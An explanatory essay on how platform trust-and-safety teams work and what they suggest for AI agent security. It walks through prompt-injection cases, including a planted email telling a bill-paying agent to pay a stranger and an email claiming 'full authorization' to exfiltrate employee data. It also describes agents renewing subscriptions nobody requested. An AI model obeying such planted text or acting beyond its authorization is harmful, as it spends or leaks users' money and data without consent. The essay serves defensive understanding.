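# How platform trust and safety organizations shaped, and may shape, AI agent security

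## What trust and safety teams do, and what securing an AI agent involves

Trust and safety is the internet industry's term for the policies, staff and systems a platform uses to prevent and respond to abuse of its service. The term emerged between 1999 and 2010, with eBay as an early adopter, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Early teams dealt with problems such as fraud, spam and phishing. Social media then expanded their work to include everything users post for one another, and the teams began writing the rules as well as enforcing them.

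Agent security is a much newer line of work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, such as browsing, making purchases, sending email or running code. Securing one means keeping outsiders from hijacking it and keeping it from taking actions its user didn't authorize. Companies that sell agents now have to decide who checks a product before launch and whether that person can stop the launch, as platforms did years earlier.

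Practitioners and vendors wrote the clearest accounts of trust and safety work and of AI agent security, but these accounts are a better guide to recommended practice than to what teams actually do. The more damning evidence about platforms comes from court exhibits, leaked documents and testimony, most of it about a few companies, especially Meta.

### One abuse problem, from first report to product change

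*How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, by Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, describes the work at the video-meeting company Zoom, where all three were on the team. Before the spring of 2020, one customer support specialist handled most abuse reports, and a support manager helped with the harder ones. Most reports concerned online sex and drug parties, whose organizers kept reporting each other to get rivals removed from the platform. Then the pandemic brought in schools, churches and community groups, and strangers began breaking into their meetings. The early intruders were often students trying to get out of class. Later ones organized on social media, traded leaked meeting credentials and arrived in crowds with hateful or illegal material.

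Such a problem falls to operations, which handles reports day by day. Zoom's analysts took reports through a shared email address. The emails rarely contained enough information, so analysts had to write back to people who were already upset, which made each case take longer. The queue ran in order of arrival, which favored old cases, insistent complainants and anyone who knew a Zoom employee, and a serious case could wait behind a prank. A few weeks in, Zoom froze new features for 90 days and moved its staff to work on privacy, safety and security.

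Zoom's engineers did much of the repair. They built a way to report someone from inside the meeting, which had to be easy for a panicked host to find but not so easy that it led to many false reports. The software automatically attached the meeting's technical records, sorted reports by severity, and put each one on a single page where an analyst could read it and act on it.

Policy staff write the rules that analysts apply. Zoom's terms of service already banned almost anything objectionable in one long clause, but its trust and safety team found decisions easier to explain under narrower rules. The team wrote its first Community Standards when Zoom was about to launch a public directory of events, which would need them immediately. To settle the gray areas, the team showed executives mock-ups of fictional events and polled them before letting them discuss each case.

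Zoom set up four levels of review for cases that its rules do not settle. Front-line reviewers, some of them employed by a contractor, pass cases they cannot decide quickly to Zoom's own analysts, who pass those they cannot settle to the team's leaders. If the leaders cannot agree, the case goes to a panel of eight employees from across the company. The evidence is often limited at every level because Zoom does not monitor live meetings. Analysts work mostly from technical records, ask whether a violation is more likely than not, and dismiss many reports.

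Data scientists estimate how much abuse there is and whether countermeasures reduce it. Zoom also used data from past reports in models that look for abuse before anyone complains. Investigators pursue organized groups and repeat offenders. Legal and law-enforcement staff answer requests from police and courts, and Zoom linked its systems to the FBI and to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material so that the most serious reports would reach them directly.

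The last stage is a change to the product. Hosts gained control over who could enter, speak or share video, and a button that suspends all activity while they remove and report an intruder. Another tool searches public posts for meeting links and warns the host. Maxim and colleagues report that analysts went from near burnout to clearing their queues. This is the team's assessment of its own work, but the mechanics they describe are specific enough to be credible.

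Few companies divide the work exactly this way. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* has a longer list, including product managers who are responsible for a problem such as hate speech from strategy to execution, and notes that one person may fill several roles at small companies. *An Introduction to Trust and Safety* (Stamos, 2026), a Stanford lecture by Facebook's former security chief, lists only four functions: policy and research, product and engineering, operations, and investigations. Larger departments may also group staff by product or type of abuse, according to TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*.

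### Growth teams and the normal path to launch

A growth team is a product team that management judges by how many users the product has, how active they are or how many stay. It might redesign the sign-up page, send more notifications or suggest more people to follow. Its goals can conflict with trust and safety work even if everyone on the team cares about preventing harm, because blocking fake accounts lowers the user count and an extra check at sign-up turns away some honest people along with the spammers.

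A new feature usually starts with a product manager's proposal. Designers and engineers build it, the company tries it on a small share of users, and analysts compare those users with everyone else. If the results are good, the company gradually extends the feature to everyone. Lawyers, privacy staff and trust and safety staff join at some point in this process, and how early they join affects how much they can change. Maxim and colleagues imagine a product team announcing that customers can post reviews from next week. The company has no rules for reviews, no way to remove offensive ones, and no way to tell whether a reviewer bought the item. The safety team could have asked for all three at the design stage, when they were easy to add, but a week before launch it can only ask for a delay or accept the result.

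Stamos (2026) writes in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety* that many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center" and a drag on the product, because it disables ads, slows development, blocks accounts and reduces engagement. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* makes the milder point that protecting users may conflict with several company aims, including growth.

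### What an agent is, and how it goes wrong

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses a working description close to the one above: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. One example is an agent that reads a person's email and can pay their bills. Similar products are on sale. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can access a user's emails, logins and calendar. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or noticing that a television the user bought has become cheaper and starting a refund request once the user approves.

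An outsider can hijack such an agent without the user's password. Suppose the user asks it to pay this month's bills. The agent opens the inbox, where a stranger has sent what looks like a notice from the electricity company with new bank details. Further down, the stranger has added a note to any AI assistant reading the email, claiming that the user has already approved the change. The agent's language model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text and has no reliable way to tell which text has the user's authority, so the agent pays the stranger.

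Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. (The Frontier Model Forum also uses the term when a user types the malicious text in directly.) The attack works in tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had reported to the company. The email, a dull message about restructuring, told the assistant it had "full authorization" to look up an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. The attack succeeded in half of the trials when the user made one particular request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found against the agent in its Atlas browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and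 sent the chief executive the user's resignation.

The agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. The bill-paying agent might find a notice that the user's online storage plan lapses on Friday, and pay for another year. The payee is familiar and the sum is under the limit, but nobody asked for the renewal. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a business example in which an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription to continue its work. An employee would recognize the renewal as a new commitment and ask. Conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules, but the agent may infer that renewing helps with the task. The guide's central distinction is therefore between what an agent can reach with a working login and what someone has authorized it to do there.

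Criminals' use of their own agents to attack other people is a separate problem, which the Frontier Model Forum does not include in agent security.

### The main defenses

Four defenses recur in the industry's guidance, and the bill-paying agent can illustrate each:

- Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs, so that it can pay three named companies up to a set amount and nobody else.
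- Sandboxing means running the agent in a closed-off environment, so that a hijacked agent cannot get at other files on the computer or send data to arbitrary addresses.
- A confirmation step makes the agent stop and ask the user before it does something costly or irreversible, such as paying a new payee.
- Monitoring records what the agent does and looks for anything odd, so that someone can stop it, withdraw its access and work out what happened.

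Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to detect them. Both help, but OpenAI reports that filters usually miss the more developed attacks, because recognizing one is about as hard as recognizing a lie. It advises limiting what a successful attack can achieve, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can give because some customers will deceive the worker.

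Each of these limits makes the agent somewhat less useful. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The bill-paying agent has all three, and removing any one would make it much safer but much less useful. People who see many confirmation steps click through them, which leaves what the brief calls an "illusion of oversight." Monitoring may catch a problem only after the agent has made a payment that nobody can reverse.

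### Four grades of authority to block a launch

Somebody has to decide whether the bill-paying agent is safe enough to release. Suppose a security team finds that planted invoices still fool it, and the product team wants to launch on Tuesday. How much authority the security team has depends on what it can do at that point:

- Being consulted: the team writes a memo, the product lead reads it, and the agent launches on Tuesday as planned.
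- Setting conditions: the agent may launch, but only if the user must approve every payment to a new payee.
- Delaying: the team can hold the launch until the agent passes a repeat of the test, though everybody expects it to ship in the end.
- Refusing: the team can decide that the agent will not be released with the power to pay, and the product team's only recourse is someone more senior.

An override occurs when that more senior person releases the product despite the objection. If the chief executive always reverses a team's refusals, the team in practice has only the right to be consulted, whatever its charter says.

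The grades describe a power that some person or team holds, but a single event may not show who holds it. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots less than a day after delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The Dots agents ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The delay shows that somebody at OpenAI could delay a model, but not whether safety staff held that power or executives used it on their advice. Similarly, Zoom's 90-day freeze delayed new features, but it does not establish that the trust and safety team could have ordered the freeze.

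### Why compare the two, and where the comparison breaks down

Trust and safety teams and agent security teams both work against people who adapt. Stamos points out that abusers often use products as they were designed to work. The same applies to agents, since a hijacker needs only the abilities an agent is meant to have, such as sending email or paying bills. OpenAI likens prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls that comparison misleading. One reason to be wary of it is that a con artist has to fool people more or less one by one, while a planted text that fools one copy of a model may well fool the others.

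Agent security also resembles trust and safety in its scale. Zoom's analysts fell behind when millions of new users arrived, and no company could have a person check every action of a popular agent. OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026, so even a rare failure could happen often.

Agent security teams also work under pressure to ship. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* describes OpenAI responding to rivals' personal agents, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the December expansion as part of the same contest. More confirmation steps would add friction to a product that OpenAI advertises as finding "ways to help before you ask," so a security reviewer who asks for them may have the same argument that trust and safety teams have with growth teams.

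The comparison is weakest on responsibility. A platform mostly judges what its users post, and European law long reflected this. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* recounts that the law exempted hosting services from liability for users' content as long as they removed illegal material quickly once they knew of it. An agent company, by contrast, is responsible for what its own product does. If the bill-paying agent renews a storage plan without being asked, the company has no offending user to ban. Stamos similarly argues that with AI image and text generators, the platform is itself the tool that produces the harmful material.

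This difference gives an agent company more control, because it can change the agent that misbehaved, while a platform cannot retrain its users. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks, the company retrained the Atlas agent and sent the new version to every user. However, a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, while an agent's mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Platform practices that tolerate some errors and correct them on appeal therefore transfer badly to agents with access to money.

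The distinction between the two is also less clear than it looks. OpenAI's enterprise guide says that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome." This is a vendor's position, and it would move much of the burden to OpenAI's business customers. Platforms, meanwhile, are starting to face liability for their own designs. Stamos notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive products and awarded $6 million in damages, with hundreds of similar cases pending.

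## How trust and safety became a department, and who staffs it

eBay, one of the first companies with a department called Trust and Safety, started out with a theory of why it would not need one. Pierre Omidyar, its libertarian founder, put the site online over the Labor Day weekend of 1995 under the name AuctionWeb. Kashkooli (2010), in *The Making of a Modern Market*, describes it as an attempt to build the perfect market of economic theory. Individuals would trade on equal terms, with equal access to information, and nobody would interfere.

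### eBay's self-policing market

Omidyar left eBay's users to police each other. The company never handled the goods, but after a sale the buyer and seller could each leave public feedback about the other, marked positive, neutral or negative. Boyd (2002), in *In Community We Trust*, studied this system through eBay's public statements, its users' message boards and interviews with executives. He found that self-interest lay behind the talk of community, since traders with public records have a good reason to behave. Brad Handler, then eBay's associate general counsel, told him in 1999 that the rule had been caveat emptor (let the buyer beware) from the beginning, with tools such as feedback to help.

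Most sales went well, including 98% of Boyd's own, but the failures were embarrassing. A thirteen-year-old bid more than $3 million on various items in 1999. Sellers listed a kidney and a baby boy. When the *Today* show auctioned an autographed jacket for charity, bids reached $200,000, but the highest genuine bid was $11,400. eBay made a large donation as well. Some trademark owners alleged that at least half of the goods sold under their names were fakes. Public feedback does little to stop a child who never meant to pay, because it restrains people who plan to keep trading.

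Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, wanted what she called a "well-lit marketplace," regulated from the center. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, argues from internal and external company documents that the new department reconciled her vision with Omidyar's. It let eBay present its monitoring of users as protection for them, so central control no longer seemed to contradict the ideal of community. Boyd observed eBay partway through this change. By 2002 it had added insurance, escrow and electronic payment, but it still mainly told customers that the community kept them safe. He worried that the new controls would weaken the trust they were meant to support. Kashkooli is less nostalgic and thinks eBay grew because its managers made one-time trades between strangers less risky and managed the often conflicting interests of buyers and sellers.

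Guarna ties the department's rise to commercial pressure as eBay grew from a startup into a public multinational. Buyers who fear fraud don't bid, so eBay's safety and sales staff probably wanted the same thing much of the time. Guarna also argues that other major platforms adopted the practices eBay developed. Those platforms probably did not have the same incentives. On a social network, safety and commercial goals are much less aligned, because an infuriating post still attracts comments.

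eBay may have been less original than this history suggests. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023), in *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*, use "customer service" for the model in which professionals decide what behavior is acceptable, with little input from members. They think the shift toward it began in the late 1980s and was complete by the mid-1990s, when eBay had barely opened. Before that, users had more say. On Usenet, the discussion network of the academic internet, a new group needed a two-thirds vote and at least 100 more votes for than against. In LambdaMOO, a virtual world made of text, the administrators announced in 1993 that they were handing discipline over to the players, who had approved 44 changes to the place by 1996.

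Usenet's customs did not survive mass membership. After a law firm posted an advertisement to 5,500 groups, some administrators who had respected the free-speech norm began blocking spammers on their own authority. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci call their history "opinionated and personal," and Zuckerman built an early moderation department at Tripod, a homepage service. *Histories and Ruptures in Platform Governance* (Guarna, de Keulenaar and colleagues, 2026) also places eBay beside an earlier case, a chat service on CompuServe. The safest reading is that central control existed before eBay, which gave it a lasting name and a moral justification. Even eBay's role in the name is uncertain, because *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) calls the name's specific origins unknown.

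### What customer service, law and security passed on

Trust and safety departments grew out of three older functions, and many still work like one or another of them.

Trust and safety teams inherited the complaint queue from customer service. Techdirt's *A Natural History Of Trust & Safety* describes a hypothetical startup that is improving its product when messages begin to arrive at its help address. Many are login questions or complaints about the shape of a button, which an ordinary support team can handle. Reports of abuse arrive at the same address, and Maxim and colleagues say that the first trust and safety employees at many small technology companies, as at Zoom, belong to customer support. A support desk handles individual complaints about single incidents. It can close a case but usually can't change the feature that caused it, so a team that grows out of a support desk has to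 acquire that ability elsewhere.

Trust and safety teams took formal procedures and some of their leaders from the legal profession. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 required companies operating in the United States to set up a process for handling material that might infringe copyright. Blackwell counts this among the reasons the work became professional. Alexander Macgillivray was Twitter's general counsel and also headed its trust and safety, public policy, communications and corporate development, according to a biographical note in Data & Society's *Origins of Trust and Safety*. Zoom hired an experienced lawyer to run its team when it made trust and safety a separate function in May 2020. That team adopted legal habits. Its leaders record their rulings in a "decision bank," users can appeal, and members of the panel that hears the hardest cases take an oath at a swearing-in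 ceremony.

What trust and safety took from information security is easier to see in its methods than in its organization charts. A security team expects an opponent who will change tactics, while a support desk mostly deals with customers who want help. Stamos teaches his students to look at who the abusers are and what networks they belong to, how they behave, and what they post. His list of jobs includes investigators with titles such as "threat intelligence investigator." One of Zoom's tools finds users whose passwords may have leaked in a breach elsewhere, so that the passwords can be reset before an intruder logs in.

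Where a trust and safety team sits in a company affects what it can do. Maxim and colleagues suspect that most teams start out wherever the first people to do the work happened to sit. If the abuse is mainly credit card fraud or attacks with stolen passwords, they suggest placing the team in engineering or finance. Otherwise they advise looking for a leader who understands the work, who will leave the team alone to do it, or who is close to the company's important decisions. Their advice to look for a leader with influence suggests that a team can't take a good reporting line for granted.

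Zoom's head of trust and safety could call on a large group but had no authority over the engineers in it who could change the product. Two years after the crisis, Zoom had a core team of 27, and about 35 specialists elsewhere in the company worked with it. The head of trust and safety belonged to the compliance function, under a chief compliance, ethics and privacy officer who reported to the chief operating officer. The engineers who built the safety tools mostly worked on nothing else, but they reported to Engineering. This arrangement seems to have worked, since the tools got built, but the whole company had stopped to deal with the same problem. At another time, an engineering manager with a new product to finish might have set other priorities.

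Trust and safety teams also had to obtain the power to settle individual cases. Maxim and colleagues write that executives usually make the controversial decisions when a company is new to this work, and that handing those decisions over "is a big deal." Zoom's team asked executives for explicit backing and thought it would need a record of good judgment to keep it. This power is also limited, since a panel that can expel a customer has no obvious right to hold back a feature's launch.

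### From crisis to profession

TSPA calls the rise of social media perhaps the most important development for the field. Charlotte Willner, who later became TSPA's executive director, built Facebook's first safety operations team.

Maxim and colleagues write that trust and safety teams are "most often born in a crisis," when cryptocurrency scammers are already contacting users, or fake reviews are already sending people to sites that steal their passwords, and someone assigns whoever is available. This is an informed impression based on conversations with other companies, not a count. Blackwell repeats the phrase but takes it from them, so it adds no independent support. Zoom certainly fits the description, but eBay fits less well because, by Guarna's account, its department took shape over years as the company matured.

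A crisis affects who gets hired for trust and safety. During its own, Zoom took a program manager from marketing, a lawyer who had been serving several other teams, and analysts from customer support. More than half of the first members had never done trust and safety work, but they knew Zoom's internal tools and whom to call, which Maxim and colleagues value highly. Most later recruits came with experience from other companies.

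By then companies had a profession to recruit from. Practitioners founded the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) and its sister body, the Trust & Safety Foundation, in 2020. The *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* followed in 2021, and TSPA held its first annual conference, TrustCon, in 2022. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose members are companies, focuses on industry-wide policy. These bodies give practitioners colleagues, training material and a shared vocabulary, but not the standing to refuse a launch. A safety manager who objects to one still depends on the employer for a job.

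Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) reports that Willner told the audience at TrustCon in 2025 that "so many things are not getting better," without naming any company. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, had waited more than six months for a leader in the field to object publicly as platforms weakened their rules, and none had. Workers told him they feared for their jobs and, because of the threats they receive, for their safety. Some said their daily work had hardly changed, and that new laws had pushed their companies to do more about child safety. Newton thinks European regulation helped turn the field from an idealistic effort into legal compliance. He is a columnist with a strong view, but workers who cannot criticize a decision in public have one less way to influence it.

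Academic research offers little evidence of how much influence trust and safety staff have inside their companies. Knittel and Menking (2024), in *Bridging Theory & Practice*, reviewed 75 articles and books on harassment and cyberbullying. In 60% of them, researchers collected data from users or studied their posts, and in another 13% they looked at people who help with moderation, such as volunteers. The day-to-day work of professionals hardly appeared. The review covers two disciplines and two search terms, so other fields may have studied this work more. Still, the gap helps explain why so much of what outsiders know about these departments comes from their own members, regulators and leaks.

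### How many people do the work

More than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide, according to a TSPA estimate that Blackwell cites. The estimate covers staff in policy, operations, compliance, product, research and engineering. Meta reports 40,000 people in "safety and security," but this figure includes security staff and may use different definitions, so it does not show Meta's share of the profession.

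Meta's 40,000 came at the end of a long expansion. Newton dates the big platforms' investment to the backlash against them that began in 2016, and suggests that it peaked before Joe Biden took office. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook was spending billions of dollars to keep harmful content off its platform. The spending and headcount show effort, but they are poor indications of authority, because a company can add thousands of people who apply rules to posts without letting any of them change a product.

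Many of the people who apply a platform's rules work for contractors such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs, often in countries where wages are lower. Blackwell, summarizing earlier research, describes moderators who review hundreds of items a day, decide in seconds, and have to memorize complicated rules that keep changing. Headcounts that combine contractors and employees hide a difference in what they can change. A contractor who notices that a feature attracts predators can remove posts one by one, while an engineer inside the company might redesign the feature if a manager allows it.

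Blackwell's own evidence comes from workshops with 33 practitioners from companies and civil society, who complained of chronic underinvestment and business incentives that conflict with safety. The group is too small to show how common these problems are across the industry, but its members ranged from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents, so the complaints don't come only from junior staff.

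The expansion ended in 2022 and 2023. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its workforce in half, and other platforms soon made cuts too. Newton lists Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies with repeated layoffs, and Knittel and Menking mention smaller budgets for internal research. It is hard to say how many safety jobs disappeared. A tracker that Blackwell cites counts about 660,000 layoffs at technology companies since April 2022, but those include every kind of job. In his 2026 lecture, Stamos says that Google cut about a third of Jigsaw, its unit for online threats, and that Meta moved 700 people to work on the growth of its Reels videos while refusing to hire for child protection. Both claims are single lines on a lecture slide, without Meta's response, so they are weaker evidence than a company's own figures.

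### The record from X

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, obtained such figures from Twitter, now called X, and published them in 2024. According to *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X said that since the acquisition it had cut its global trust and safety staff by a third, its safety engineers by 80%, the moderators it employs directly by more than half, and its public policy staff by almost 80%.

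This is the best before-and-after record of a safety department. It compares one company's own numbers from either side of a known date, and it counts engineers separately from other staff, which general layoff counts do not.

If total staff falls by a third while engineers fall by 80%, the engineers' share of the department drops to about 30% of what it was, for example from ten per hundred staff to three. Some other group must have had smaller cuts, most likely moderators employed by contractors. X therefore kept much of its capacity to review posts but lost most of its capacity to build or repair the systems that find them. Anyone who looked only at the total would have missed this, and might even have been reassured that safety staff fell by a third in a company that halved its workforce.

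The effect on users is much harder to establish. Blackwell cites research finding that the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the weeks after Musk took over. But X also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, and Musk's open dislike of the old rules may have encouraged some people to test them. All of this happened at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the loss of engineers.

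The figures also don't show who could stop a launch, before or after the cuts. Twitter's larger department may not have had that power in 2022, or it could have lost it on the day of the sale, before any engineers left. The cuts do show that the new owner could remove most of the department's technical staff, and that the department could not prevent it.

### Facebook's Civic Integrity team

At Facebook, as Meta was then called, one team could build things but struggled to get them released. Most of the evidence comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the team, who copied internal documents before leaving in 2021. Her lawyers gave them to Congress, and a group of news organizations obtained redacted versions. Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* (2021) combines them with interviews and the company's reply. The documents may not be representative,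 because Haugen chose what to copy and employees who write long internal memos about a problem are probably more worried about it than most. But they were written at the time and are often specific.

Civic Integrity began in 2018 from a product team that made election-day reminders and information for voters, so unlike Zoom's team, it started among people who built features. According to one former employee who took part in the discussions, Zuckerberg agreed to the new mission but at first gave it no additional staff, so the group had to divide its time between its old election tools and policing harmful political content. This account comes from a single unnamed person and should carry less weight than the documents.

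The team later grew and took on other kinds of dangerous content, but it faced high barriers whenever it wanted to launch something. It had to explain how each proposal might affect growth and engagement. Its engineers could write a countermeasure, but other people decided whether it would reach users. The safety team was therefore seeking approval for its own work, whereas a launch review is usually pictured as a safety team examining a product team's feature.

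An internal report from October 2019 shows why this mattered. The team's main tool was demotion, which makes a post appear lower in people's feeds. But the ranking system promoted some posts by a factor of hundreds because they attracted reactions. If it multiplied a post's score by 300 and the integrity team then cut the result by 90%, the post would still have 30 times its original score and might still be among the first things a user saw. The report's author worried that the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams inside the same company. More people working on demotion would not have solved this, because the team needed a say over promotion, which others controlled.

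Another group did have the power to refuse. According to a December 2020 document, Facebook's public policy staff, who deal with governments and politicians, "commonly veto launches" that would hurt politically sensitive actors. Its author wanted a firewall between those employees and the people who design the platform. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the team responsible for the content rules also takes advice from operations, engineering, safety, human rights, civil rights and communications staff. His reply leaves open who could veto a change to the algorithm. If the document is right, Facebook had given the authority to block a launch to the team that protected its political relationships.

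Osborne also rejected as inaccurate the wider charge that Facebook encourages bad content, and said its teams have to balance free expression against safety every day. Some review of the safety team's proposals was reasonable, because a team that could demote whatever it judged harmful, without explaining the downsides to anyone, would have had a great deal of power over political speech. But reviewers assessed the proposals on growth and engagement, where safety measures often do badly.

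In December 2020, while misinformation about the presidential election result was still spreading, Facebook disbanded Civic Integrity and folded it into a larger group called Central Integrity. Haugen told Congress that it felt like "a betrayal of the promises" Facebook had made to people who had worked hard to protect the election. A merger can have an innocent purpose, such as applying one team's methods to more kinds of abuse, and the staff did not all lose their jobs, so a headcount would show little change. But the team lost its separate identity and the community its members had built, and they had no power to block the decision.

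### Meta replaces contractors with AI

In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, reduced automated detection and moved trust and safety staff from California to Texas. On March 19, 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and more on AI systems to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied human moderators. Meta had used AI to detect spam and abuse for years, but the new tools are built on large language models.

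The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its AI tools are better at spotting scams, celebrity impersonators and adult sexual solicitation, and quotes Meta as writing that the new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods." In the longer quotation in Social Media Today, however, Meta promises to deploy the systems over the next few years "once we've seen them" outperform the existing methods. Better performance is therefore a condition for a future rollout, and Meta had not announced that the systems had already met it everywhere.

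Meta says it will give AI the repetitive reviews of graphic material because they harm the people who do them, and areas such as drug sales and scams because the abusers keep changing their methods. People will still guide the process, and Meta says it will strengthen its internal workforce. Social Media Today adds that the announcement came days after reports that Meta planned to cut up to 20% of its staff, so saving money may also have been a motive. RTÉ reports that on the same day as the announcement, Meta introduced an AI assistant that helps users report scams and recover accounts, so AI is taking over support work as well as moderation.

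Stamos expects operations staff to spend less time managing vendors and more time managing AI systems, with people reviewing the difficult cases. He also cites the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board warned that AI handles context and cultural nuance poorly, removes satire and journalism that should stay up, and misses harmful posts whose authors know how to evade it.

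Meta's plan is almost the reverse of what happened at X. X lost most of its safety engineers and seems to have kept many of its contractors, while Meta intends to shed contractors and invest in its own systems. Meta's total headcount for this work could therefore fall a long way without any loss of technical capacity. The departing moderators never had the power to delay a launch, so Meta does not lose that check when they leave. But someone at Meta will have to decide when an AI system is good enough to replace them in each area. That is a launch decision about a safety product, and it matters whether the person making it is responsible for the quality of enforcement or for its cost.

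## What the teams measure, and what the numbers can prove

Meta said it would hand more moderation to AI once it had seen the new systems outperform its existing methods. Whether they do depends on what Meta measures. A filter may almost never remove an innocent post and still miss most of the abuse, and Meta could truthfully report the first result while leaving out the second.

### How to score a filter

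Stamos teaches precision, recall and prevalence with the example of an email spam filter. Platforms often publish a proactive detection rate as well. For posts that break a rule, the formulas are:

- Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rule: violating posts removed ÷ all posts removed.
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the company removed: violating posts removed ÷ all violating posts.
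- The proactive detection rate is the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them: removed posts the company found first ÷ all posts removed.
- Prevalence is the share of the platform's content that breaks the rule and got past the company. Counted by items, it is violating posts left up ÷ all posts. Counted by views, it is views of violating posts ÷ all views.

Suppose users publish 100,000 posts in a week, and 1,000 of them break the rule against hate speech. The company removes 100 posts, of which 80 broke the rule and 20 did not. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 8%. Software found 90 of the 100 removed posts before anyone complained, so the proactive rate is 90%. The company can advertise a 90% proactive rate even though 920 of the 1,000 posts that broke the rule are still up.

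The proactive rate leaves out the posts that the company missed, so it can rise as the service gets worse. If the company stopped acting on user reports, it would remove only the 90 posts its software found, and its proactive rate would be 100%. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta found in 2023 that it had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid scam reports from users.

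Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is also misleading when abuse is rare. A filter that removed nothing would be 99% accurate, because it would be right about 99,000 of the 100,000 posts.

Prevalence includes the hateful posts that were missed. Measured by items, it is 920 out of 100,000, or 0.92%. Measured by views, it depends on how often the hateful posts were seen. If the week's posts had 10 million views and the hateful ones got 20,000 of them, prevalence is 0.2%. If the ranking system promoted the hateful posts because people were arguing underneath, they might get 300,000 views, and prevalence would be 3%. Views are closer to what users experience. Slow removal also raises the figure, because a post taken down after three days has usually already received most of its views. Stamos reports that Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced Meta's American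 fact-checkers, took 65.7 hours on average to appear. But counting views gives very little weight to some serious abuse, such as a threat sent to one person, which counts as a single view.

To estimate recall or prevalence, a company needs to know how much abuse it missed, so it has people label a random sample of posts. In the example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 92 hateful posts. If only one post in a million were abusive, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain none.

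Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. In April 2020, Facebook's researchers proposed letting its software delete posts that were only probably against the rules, which might have reduced such material by as much as 17%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The case against Mark Zuckerberg*, which carries the Washington Post's reporting on Haugen's documents, recounts that Zuckerberg supported this only for emergencies. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, disputed that and said the company had adopted the change for several kinds of content. A former employee also told the paper that Civic Integrity staff had to estimate how many legitimate posts each project would take down by mistake. That requirement is reasonable as long as somebody also estimates how much abuse would stay up if the project didn't launch.

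AI companies have the same problem with filters that block dangerous requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, recall held steady and the filter blocked far fewer harmless requests. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because a filter that missed more dangerous requests would also block less.

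### Facebook's 94% and its researchers' 5%

Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In internal documents, the company's researchers estimated that it was removing less than 5% of the hate speech on Facebook.

Both numbers can be right because they have different denominators. In Facebook's quarterly enforcement reports, about 94% was the proactive rate for hate speech, meaning the share of posts Facebook acted on that its systems had found before a user reported them. The newspaper's phrase describes something slightly different, the share of discovered hate speech that Facebook removed. Both measures exclude hateful posts that Facebook never noticed. The researchers divided by all hate speech, so their estimate is close to recall. If Facebook removed 50 of 1,000 hateful posts and its software found 47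 of those 50 first, the proactive rate would be 94%, but Facebook would have removed only 5% of the hateful posts, leaving 950 up.

The estimate of under 5% has its own weaknesses. It depends on how the researchers sampled posts and what their reviewers considered hateful, and the article does not specify whether they counted posts or views. It also covers only removal, though Facebook often demoted posts instead. A hateful post that was demoted so that almost nobody saw it would still count as a failure. Lever's reply did not address this figure. She said the wider case against Zuckerberg relied on "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context."

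Even so, the researchers came much closer to what a member of Congress would want to know. Someone who hears "94%" in a hearing about hate speech will probably think most of it has been removed.

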